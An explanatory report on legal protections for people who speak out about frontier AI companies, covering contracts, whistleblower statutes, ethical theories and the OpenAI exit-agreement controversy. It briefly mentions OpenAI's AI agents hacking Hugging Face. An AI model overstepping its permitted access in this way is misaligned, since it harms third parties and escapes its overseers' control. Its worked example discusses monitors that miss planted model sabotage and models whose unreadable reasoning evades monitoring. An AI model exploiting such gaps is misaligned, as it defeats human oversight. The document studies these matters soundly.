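# Speaking out about AI companies: the rights of employees, contractors and academic partners

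## Who is bound to silence, and what kinds of speech are at issue

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and most such companies have their headquarters in California. Their staff and the outsiders who work with them often learn of a risk or a risky decision before anyone else. Contracts, pay and the fear of dismissal discourage many of them from speaking about it.

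Whistleblowing means disclosing wrongdoing or danger, discovered through one's work, to someone who can act on it. Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing people for some of these disclosures, which are called protected disclosures. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to someone because they spoke up.

Insiders matter in this industry because most of what outsiders know about an unreleased model comes from the company that made it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work, and that they have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society.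 Even outside scrutiny tends to depend on the company's permission. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in summer 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the internal records, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Evidence from older industries gives some idea of how much wrongdoing insiders expose and what happens to them afterwards. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites a figure of 40% for the share of fraud that whistleblowers expose in other fields, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least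 90% worked for the organisation they exposed. Half reported first to someone inside it, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. These are famous cases in which the disclosure got attention, so the rates may be quite different for employees whose complaints never become known.

### The people, and what binds each of them

An employee of a frontier company normally signs a confidentiality agreement on joining, which forbids revealing the company's non-public information. Pay gives employees at least as strong a reason to stay silent. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% in equity, meaning shares or share-like units. Equity usually arrives in instalments, so someone who loses the job loses the instalments still to come. Many employees are also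 not US citizens and depend on the company to sponsor their visas. If dismissed, they may have to leave the country, which makes it hard to fight the dismissal in court.

Former employees no longer depend on the company for a salary, but their confidentiality agreements usually still bind them. They may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is based on public facts. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements made departing staff accept such a clause or give up their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

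Contractors sign similar confidentiality terms but have less legal protection, since many laws cover only people who count as employees. Some work for a staffing firm, so the company whose conduct worries them is not formally their employer. *Was it something I said?* (Garden, 2022), a survey of US law on employee speech, describes how the federal labour board has reversed itself on whether subcontracted workers have the same rights at a worksite as people employed there directly.

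Outside evaluators are independent organisations that a company lets test its models or examine its safety work. They are bound by the terms of access, and wanting to be let in again can also keep them quiet. Much of the law that protects people who speak out does not cover them. Ganz and Koch point out that statutes written for employees leave out people who act in a voluntary capacity, including some of those best placed to notice a danger. Employees may also hesitate to speak to evaluators. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), staff with confidentiality agreements may fear that answering a reviewer's questions breaches their contract.

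Academics are tied to an AI company through its funding, its data or a second appointment there. Tenured professors are unusually well protected because, unlike most American employees, they can be dismissed only for cause, and the company cannot take away their university job. Doctoral students on the same projects do not have tenure. The company can still end a professor's grant or cut off the data, and the research agreement may give it prepublication review, a right to read, delay or change a paper before it appears. A professor with a second appointment is a company employee for part of the week and signs the same agreements as other employees.

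Companies have good reasons for much of this secrecy. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives two. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring an engineer who had access to them, and companies would have little reason to invest in research that competitors could take so easily. A public account of a model's dangerous abilities might also help someone reproduce them. Most people in this debate would keep some confidentiality, but they disagree about which warnings should override it and who should be allowed to hear them.

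### Five acts that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company is about to release a model. Its testers have found that, with a little persistence, they can get the model to give effective help with attacks on hospital computer networks. People at the company could respond in at least five ways.

Internal dissent, such as a tester's message to the head of safety arguing that a release should wait, does not raise a confidentiality issue because the information stays within the company. The law protects such dissent only in part. California's main whistleblower statute, *Labor Code § 1102.5* (2026), protects employees who tell a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, about something they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. Plain disagreement about risk does not qualify. Ganz and Koch describe a further problem specific to safety staff. The company pays them to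 raise concerns, and in some states an employer can argue that a warning given as part of the job is not whistleblowing.

A report to an authority goes to a body with official power over the matter, as when the tester sends the results in confidence to the state attorney general. Whistleblower statutes are written mainly for this kind of report, and most existing protection applies to it.

Public criticism means publicly disagreeing with the employer's policies or priorities, and it need not involve inside information. For example, an engineer might post under her own name that the company releases models too quickly, citing only documents the company has published. She has not breached confidentiality, but she may have violated a non-disparagement clause if she signed one. Even if she didn't, in many cases her employer can legally dismiss her for the post.

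Leaking means passing confidential information, without permission, to someone outside who has no official role in receiving it. A colleague who sends the unpublished test report to a newspaper is in a far worse legal position than the tester, even if his motives are as good. A company can sue over a disclosed trade secret, and prosecutors can sometimes bring charges. Even the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would not have changed this. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, note that it covers warnings of danger given to government officials or within the company, but not to the press or watchdog groups.

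Conscientious refusal is declining to do assigned work because one believes it is wrong. For example, an engineer might tell her manager, and nobody else, that she will not prepare a model for release. Secrecy rules are not relevant because she has disclosed nothing, but her refusal calls into question her employer's right to direct her work.

In disputes, the two sides often disagree about which of these acts took place. Sending test results to an outside evaluator is ordinary work if the company approved it but may be a leak otherwise, and approval can be informal or half-remembered. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The employees said, according to KJZZ, that the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers.

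### Why the First Amendment does not restrain a private employer

The Constitution does not protect what private-sector employees say about their employer, though Americans often assume it does. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Fourteenth extends that ban to the states, but neither mentions companies.

The Supreme Court restated the rule in 2019 in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck*. Two producers had made a film critical of the private non-profit that ran Manhattan's public-access television channels. The non-profit later suspended them from its services, and they sued. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the non-profit was a private body and that the First Amendment did not limit its choice of speakers. A private body counts as an arm of the state only in a few circumstances, for instance when it exercises a power that has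 traditionally belonged to government alone, and very few powers qualify. A government licence, contract or monopoly is not enough, nor is heavy regulation. It seems to follow that a frontier company does not owe its staff freedom of speech merely because it sells models to the government.

Lower courts apply the same reasoning to employers directly. *#No Filter*, a note by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a New Jersey case in which an employee named McVey argued that constitutional limits on government should also bind her private employer. The court looked at similar cases in other states and rejected the argument.

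Government employees do have a limited claim of this kind. Garden explains that it covers them when they speak as citizens, but rarely when they speak about their own working conditions. This matters for academics because professors at state universities are government employees, while those at private universities are not. Garden adds that the First Amendment can also work against employees, because companies have free-speech rights too and may invoke them against a law that restricts what they say to their workers.

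### At-will employment

The starting point is the employment contract, which in the United States is usually at will. The employer may dismiss the worker for any reason the law does not forbid, even a bad one, or for no reason. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 2922* (2024), either party may end a job of no fixed term by giving notice to the other. The same default holds in every state except Montana, where an employer needs good cause.

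Under at-will employment, either side may end the job at any time. Because the employer does not have to explain a dismissal, a worker dismissed for speaking has to find a legal exception and show that the facts fit it. An employer who must show good cause, by contrast, has to explain what harm the worker did.

The many exceptions to at-will employment are mostly narrow. Union contracts usually require just cause for dismissal, but they cover only about 6% of private-sector workers. Labour law protects concerted activity, meaning employees acting together over their working conditions, which may or may not include a dispute about product safety. Whistleblower statutes protect specific disclosures made to designated recipients. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. This rule can protect someone who warns about public safety, but the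 Institute for Law & AI cautions that even a lawyer often cannot predict how a court will apply it.

Garden adds that market power can protect a worker where the law does not, because an employer hesitates to lose someone it cannot replace. Senior AI researchers have more of this power than almost any other employees in the country, but they also have unusually large sums at stake. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that most OpenAI staff are employed at will and could forfeit lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed them.

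### Dangers that break no law

Ordinary whistleblower law developed to address fraud and breaches of safety rules, and it assumes that someone has broken an existing rule. Under Section 1102.5, for example, the employee does not have to be right, but must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. If lawmakers have written no rule against a practice, the employee has no violation to report.

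Bullock and Arnold imagine a routine safety test showing that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but before one it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. An employee who took the results to a government agency could not count on any remedy if the company then fired her.

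Trade-secret law has the same gap. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore lack protection against both dismissal and a lawsuit.

California narrowed the gap in 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). As Ben Gantt of Harvard Law School explains, it protects certain employees who warn of a "catastrophic risk". This is roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in one of a few listed ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The Act covers only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect contractors,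 outside auditors or most engineers. The damage in Bullock and Arnold's example could well fall below the threshold. Gantt thinks evidence that a chatbot fosters emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes would also fall below it.

Some laws already protect people who report a danger even when no law has been broken. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and Illinois applies nearly the same test to employees generally. Railroad workers may report hazardous conditions, as the Institute for Law & AI notes in a separate commentary. But protection is uneven. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whistleblower law is generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the models. Much of the protection that private employees have comes from state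 law. In a joint letter opposing any federal override of state AI laws, Transparency International U.S. (2025) and other groups warned that an override would endanger that protection.

Whether the "substantial and specific danger" test suits AI is disputed. Tech Policy Press' *Congress can get AI whistleblower protection right on its first try* defends it as a familiar standard that courts have not read as requiring a catastrophe. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), AI risks and their timing are so hard to foresee, and experts disagree about them so widely, that an employee may struggle to prove such a danger. These views can both be right, because the first concerns how grave a danger must be and the second how definite. A test report showing that a model gives working help with one kind of attack is very specific evidence. A researcher's conviction that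 her company is racing towards systems it will not be able to control is much less specific, but that fear moved many of the people who signed the 2024 letter. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would cover many more warnings, but probably also many more disclosures of company secrets.

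## Deciding whether speaking against an employer is justified

Whether the law protects a disclosure does not settle whether it is right to make it, since an employee may have good reason to speak without legal protection or poor reason to speak with it. Philosophers and business ethicists have debated the moral question for about half a century, mostly in relation to engineers and dangerous products. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that people often assume whistleblowing needs a justification, which implies that it is wrong unless there is good enough reason for it.

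The theories are easier to compare on a single invented case. Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company builds monitors to catch a model when it does something its developers would not want. They work largely by reading the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The company plans a successor that will do most of its reasoning in internal numbers that people cannot read. She tests a small prototype and finds that her monitors miss four in ten planted acts of sabotage, compared with one in ten for the current model. She concludes that nobody will be able to monitor the new model. Most of her colleagues have seen the same results but think that she has run too few tests and that better monitors will be ready before release. No law requires the company to build only models it can monitor.

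### De George's conditions

The best-known test comes from Richard De George, a business ethicist who wrote about the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes the passage in which De George allows an engineer to go public about a product's safety if three conditions are met: the product will do serious and considerable harm, the engineer has told her superiors, and, if they did not satisfy her, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, up to the board of directors.

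De George adds two more conditions for speaking out to be a duty. The engineer needs documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right and company policy is wrong. She also needs strong evidence that going public will prevent the harm.

The researcher can go to her superiors and perhaps to the board, if there is time before the company commits itself. The condition about harm is harder for her to meet, because De George writes of harm that the product *will* do, and she can say only that a model nobody can monitor *might* do great harm. She may speak if a serious risk is enough to meet the condition; otherwise she has to wait until the model exists and has misbehaved.

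She is unlikely to meet the conditions for a duty. Competent people have looked at her evidence and disagree with it. They hold equity in the company, so they are not impartial, but impartial outsiders cannot see the results unless the company agrees or she breaks her confidentiality agreement. She also cannot show that going public would prevent the harm, because the company might carry on or a competitor might build the same kind of model.

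De George sensibly set a high bar for a duty to speak out, because it would be harsh to demand that someone risk her job when speaking is unlikely to achieve anything. But his conditions are best read as sufficient ones, so failing to meet them does not mean that she ought to keep quiet. Using them to decide whether to speak at all would rule out nearly every warning about a technology that does not exist yet, because the convincing evidence tends to arrive together with the harm.

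It seems safer to let the strength of the researcher's evidence limit what she reveals, and to whom, than to rely on the expected benefit of speaking. That benefit is *p* × *r* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that she is right about the danger, *r* the chance that speaking averts it, and *H* the size of the harm. With a 5% chance that she is right, a 1% chance that speaking helps and 100,000 lives at risk, the result is 50 lives, which would justify a good deal of disloyalty. But a person with a frightening enough theory can make *H* as large as she likes, however thin the evidence. The researcher's prototype results are plenty for a memo to the board and may be enough for a confidential talk with a regulator, but they are not enough to justify publishing the design of the model.

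### Complicity instead of prevention

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks De George's approach fits real whistleblowers badly. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), he tests his own theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. Boisjoly had warned before the 1986 launch that the boosters' seals could fail in the cold. After the shuttle broke up, killing its crew, he told a presidential commission what had happened. By then he could not save anyone, and could at most prevent a false record. According to Santa Clara University's case study, Thiokol treated him as a traitor and eventually put him on permanent leave. Davis argues that whistleblowers commonly suffer heavily for speaking out, often have no harm left to prevent, and seldom succeed in preventing harm when there is still time.

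Davis derives the obligation to speak out from complicity. On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, if the organisation is doing serious moral wrong, and if her own work will contribute to that wrong unless she speaks. Her beliefs about the wrong and her part in it must be justified and true, but she does not have to show that disclosure will work. Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads the *Challenger* and Pinto cases. Still, his theory fits the way many people who resign from AI companies explain themselves, which is that they no longer want to be part of what the company is doing.

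On this view, the researcher has a duty to speak out if the company cites her monitors as a reason to trust the new model, because her work then helps to promote a safeguard she believes will fail. An engineer on another team who heard about the results would have no such duty. This seems odd, since he knows the same thing and could warn the same people.

Davis requires wrongdoing, though not proof that speaking out will help, and people reasonably dispute whether there is any wrongdoing in this case. Managers who take a risk in good faith, on the advice of most of their experts, may be mistaken without doing wrong. The case would change if the company had the researcher's results and still told the public or its own board that it could monitor the new model reliably. She could then point to a misleading statement, and show that it was misleading without having to prove her forecast.

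### Loyalty, and the choice between leaving and speaking

In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok treats the decision as a choice between public and private good. She finds three elements in whistleblowing: dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation. As a dissenter, the whistleblower has to get her facts right. Since she is breaching loyalty, she should try other routes first, and she owes fairness to the people she accuses. Bok also wants the risk to be concrete and fairly immediate, because people cannot act on a vague foreboding.

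The researcher meets this test reasonably well if she keeps to what she measured. "Our monitors missed four in ten planted acts of sabotage on the prototype" is a concrete claim that others can check. "The company is building something it will lose control of" is closer to the foreboding that Bok excludes. It may still be true, and it is the main worry for many AI researchers, but it suits public argument better than an accusation against named colleagues who honestly disagree.

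Philosophers disagree about how much loyalty the researcher owes her employer. Ronald Duska argued that a company is not a proper object of loyalty, because it employs people for profit and would not make sacrifices for them. Larmer holds that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty, since a loyal employee cares about her employer's real interests, and these include not doing wrong. *Is Whistle-blowing Compatible with Employee Loyalty?* (2009) rejects Larmer's argument and treats the conflict between whistleblowing and loyalty as real. In the researcher's case, Larmer's argument depends on her forecast about the model being right. If it is wrong, she has hurt the company for nothing, whatever her intentions.

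*Whistle-blowing and morality* notes that the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers places public safety ahead of duty to the employer. *Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) similarly argues that bioethicists have a special duty to speak out because, even when privately employed, they have no duty to defer to people with private interests. A similar duty may apply to a safety researcher whose company presents her as a guardian of the public. But AI researchers have no licensing body that could hold her to this duty or defend her for fulfilling it.

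The economist Albert Hirschman was more interested in what dissent achieves than in whether it is justified. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he described two ways people respond to an organisation in decline. They can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. The people who care most about quality also tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics. Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, keeps people from leaving too early and gives voice a chance to work. Voice works better when managers believe that the critic might leave.

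If the researcher resigns without explanation, the company loses the person who knows most about the problem, and a larger share of the remaining team will believe there isn't one. That is a strong reason to stay and keep raising it, but it can become an excuse, because there will always be another meeting where she might be heard. She could guard against this by deciding in advance what would make her leave, such as the company setting a release date before anyone has repeated her tests.

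### Conscience

Another argument starts from the employee's right to act on her convictions. In *Whistleblowing and Freedom of Conscience*, Haigh and Bowal (2012) propose that Canadian law should interpret whistleblowing in light of a freedom of conscience separate from freedom of religion. In their view, someone who tries to do good despite likely retaliation is acting from conscience. This argument seems to suit the researcher well, since she would have to prove only that her conviction is serious, not that the law was broken or that harm is certain.

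That is also its weakness, because her colleagues' consciences permit them to continue. Drawing on the philosopher Michel Foucault, Jing argues in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that the powers and communities around a person shape their conscience, so it is not an independent judge. A researcher who has spent years among people worried about AI catastrophe will find some dangers obvious that an equally honest engineer does not, and the engineer's surroundings have shaped his sense of what is normal just as much.

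Conscience is a better reason for refusing to do work than for disclosing information. Refusing mainly concerns a person's own conduct, and some laws already contain conscience clauses for particular kinds of work. But disclosure affects colleagues, investors and perhaps the public, who can reasonably expect the person to have evidence as well as sincere beliefs.

In *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, Ceva and Bocchiola argue that whistleblowing as personal dissent can be praiseworthy but is not a duty, and that the duty to report belongs to an organisation's own practices of accountability. On this view, a researcher who writes up her results and insists that someone respond to them is just doing her job. Jing objects that this presupposes an organisation that is already open and works well. The theory is therefore least useful to the researcher when her company ignores what she writes.

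### The employer's case for confidentiality

The company gave the researcher access to its secrets because she promised to keep them. A secret that becomes public cannot become secret again, even if a court later awards damages. The loss also falls on hundreds of colleagues whose work and savings depend on the company, and none of them agreed to let her decide. The company cannot make an exception for good motives, because an employee who copies files to warn the world looks much like one who copies them to sell.

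According to prosecutors, companies do face people who take their secrets. In February 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against Silicon Valley engineers, including a couple who allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens showing secrets of Google and another company. The couple also allegedly looked at some of the second company's material while in Iran.

On September 30, OpenAI staff found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer and Saudi national, on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI dismissed him. The company described the device as sophisticated and encrypted,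 and said it had evidence that he planned to place others but no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

The criminal complaint did not explain what Alfozan wanted the recordings for. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that prosecutors called him a danger to national security and said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers pointed out that he had been a permanent US resident since 2020 and said electronic devices found in his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ruled on November 24 that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding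 no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors answered that the investigation was continuing. As of late November, no court had convicted him.

Some information is dangerous whoever publishes it. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to publishing test results while taking care to limit "information hazards" and protect commercially sensitive material. The researcher's results are such a hazard because a list of the sabotage her monitors miss also shows how to evade them. If she posts it online, developers may later train new models on it.

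Secrecy inside a team also makes candour possible. Testers write frank reports and raise half-formed worries because they expect only colleagues to read them. If anyone might publish a draft, people will write less down and managers will invite fewer doubters to meetings, which is bad for safety. OpenAI defended the three dismissals of October 2026 by accusing the researchers of a "significant breach of trust", according to Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026).

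Finally, the dissenter may be wrong. Jonas Heese of Harvard Business School, in an interview on the site of the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes two employees who had the same information. One reported the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the other thought there was nothing to report. The more people who can disclose, the more likely it is that a mistaken one will. Suppose 20 people know the researcher's results, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that she must publish them. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and advise people in such a group to give great weight to the others' silence.

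### How far the employer's case reaches

These arguments are strong against indiscriminate leaking but much weaker against a careful warning to someone who can act on it. The researcher could tell a regulator that monitoring fails on the prototype without handing over the code. Her warning would still reveal some confidential information, since the plan to build such a model is itself valuable to competitors. But *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats this kind of secrecy as the most important reason to pay attention to whistleblowing in AI.

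The threat of spies justifies locked rooms, access logs and searches for hidden devices, such as a recorder plugged into a television. A non-disparagement clause would not stop a spy from planting such a device, so the threat is no reason to impose one. Employees can also speak out because they want better security, as when OpenAI staff warned that the company's security was too weak.

Computer security offers a model for disclosing dangerous details. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that lawmakers could draw on that field's idea of "good faith" reporting when they protect people who warn about AI. Trust also depends on how managers behave. If testers see managers go ahead with a release without answering a report, they will stop speaking frankly well before anyone leaks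 information.

The unilateralist's curse is harder to answer, and the researcher should take it seriously. Her colleagues' silence is weak evidence that they disagree with her, because people at a frontier company have strong reasons to keep quiet even when they agree. What they tell her in private is better evidence, and most of them say she is wrong. That is a good reason for her to seek more tests and a confidential hearing before she considers speaking publicly.

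### Questions to answer before acting

Someone in the researcher's position should try to answer these questions in writing, without copying company documents to do so.

- Which parts of the concern are facts, and which are forecasts? A forecast can justify a warning, but a reader should be able to see that it is one.
- What does the ablest colleague who disagrees say, and what test result would change either person's mind?
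- Has the company told its board, a regulator or the public anything that the evidence contradicts?
- Who inside has the power to change the decision and has not yet heard the argument? Is there time to reach them before the decision becomes hard to reverse?
- Who outside could act on the information, and what is the least they would need to know?
- What could a competitor or an attacker do with it?
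- Would refusing the work or resigning be enough, or would the employee's past work go on supporting a claim she believes is false?
- Can she and her family bear the loss of the job, the unvested equity and possibly the right to stay in the country? A lawyer who acts for employees can help with this one, and the time to call is before disclosing anything.

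## Reading the contract before signing or speaking

An employee who consults a lawyer should bring everything she has signed with the company. That usually means a confidentiality agreement from her first week, the rules of the equity plan and, if she has left, a separation agreement. She has the most bargaining power before she accepts the job, so she should ask for all three then, including the papers she would have to sign on leaving. Courts would refuse to enforce some terms in these documents but, as Bullock and Arnold point out, the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

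### OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024. On May 11 he wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He believed his refusal had cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets put the sum at $1.7–2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

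On May 17 the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Under the company's separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's reporting, they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, a form of equity similar to shares. OpenAI had used lifetime non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, and an executive said the threat to equity dated from 2019. Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer called that threat "egregious and unusual".

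Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that contained powers to take back equity. His signature does not prove that he had read the passage, but it makes his account harder to accept. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, accused Altman in an April 2025 court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew.

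On May 23 OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* adds that the company promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing clauses unless they were mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have lost nothing in the end by refusing to sign, though he could not have known that when he refused.

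That summer one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. They relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Press Release SEC AI Whistleblower Complaint* (2024), the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements

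- banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC;
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities;
- kept secret agreements that themselves contained securities violations;
- made employees give up the money that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers' letter to the SEC's chair was dated July 1 (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy and wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures (Grassley, 2024). AIWI found no public record of SEC action on the complaint.

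The last allegation resembled an earlier case. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. So the rule applies to private companies too, but it covers only possible securities violations. An employee can rely on it if she thinks her company misled investors about a safety test, but probably not if the company described a dangerous model honestly.

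### Confidentiality

The confidentiality agreement usually matters more than any other clause, because it covers nearly everything an insider knows that an outsider does not. A former OpenAI employee made this point in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 LessWrong post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl. Confidentiality already rules out criticism based on what a person saw inside the company, the employee wrote, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public facts. Few technology workers have openly defied a confidentiality agreement. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* names as one of the first Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested millions of Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed.

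The law overrides confidentiality for certain listeners and subjects. Besides the SEC rule, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent employees from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered safety staff from making protected disclosures. Other sections of the Labor Code let employees discuss their pay and working conditions. In *Doe v. Google* (2020), employees argued that Google's confidentiality rules broke several of these laws, and a state appeals court let their claims proceed. None of these laws protects an employee who shows test results to a journalist.

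The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidential reports of suspected lawbreaking to an official or a lawyer, and in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs confidential information, or have the contract refer to a policy that explains it.

If a contract leaves out the notice, the rest of the contract remains valid and the worker keeps the immunity. The company only loses the right to seek two things from that worker: its legal fees, and the extra damages of up to twice its actual loss that courts can award for wilful theft of secrets.

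The immunity also has limits. It applies to claims under trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract, and it does not excuse accessing files without authorisation. The employee may have to prove that she qualifies. The insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. In 2016, a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because it did not yet have the facts to tell whether he had taken the documents solely to report a violation.

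Before signing, a new employee can ask the company to add a sentence like this: "Nothing in this agreement limits my right to report a possible violation of law, or a serious danger to the public, to any government body, or to discuss it with my lawyer, without telling the company." The words about danger matter most, because existing law already mostly protects reports of violations. She can also ask the company to exclude her own pay, her working conditions and anything already public from the definition of confidential information.

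### Non-disparagement

A company can sue for defamation only over false statements, but a non-disparagement clause can also forbid true statements and opinions. OpenAI's old clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way likely to harm the company's reputation. One person who signed it said they had assumed it allowed reasonable, factual criticism, and later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable. They still thought signing had probably affected them a little, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their word.

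Since 2022 California has barred employers from using non-disparagement clauses to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including anything an employee reasonably believes to be unlawful. A separation agreement with such a clause must include this exception. The law protects an engineer who says her company lied to a regulator, but the clause may still bind her if she says the company releases models in a way that is reckless but legal.

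Federal labour law goes further in one respect. In 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, offered severance to 11 workers it had permanently furloughed if they kept the terms confidential and did not disparage it. The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 2023 that merely offering such broad terms was illegal, because they could deter workers from helping one another or the Board. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in 2024 but took no position on the Board's wider rule. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance based on a broad reading of the decision. The Board often reverses itself when its majority changes, so anyone relying on the ruling should check that it still stands. The ruling has never covered supervisors or managers, who include many senior researchers.

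The best option is to ask the company to delete the non-disparagement clause. If it refuses, a narrower version might forbid only statements the speaker knows to be false, exempt safety concerns and expire after a year. Making the clause mutual can backfire, even though it sounds fairer. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clauses were mutual.

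### Secrecy about the agreement itself

OpenAI's exit agreement required signers to keep its terms secret "now and forever", so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no criticism of the company or had promised not to voice any. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that over 500 people might have signed, some of whom had since moved into AI policy or safety testing. When the post appeared, only five had publicly reported being released.

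Some of OpenAI's release emails freed people from the non-disparagement clause, while others said only that the company did not intend to enforce the agreement. One recipient noted that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. Another realised that the secrecy clause still barred them from mentioning the non-disparagement clause they had just been released from, and asked OpenAI for permission to talk about it.

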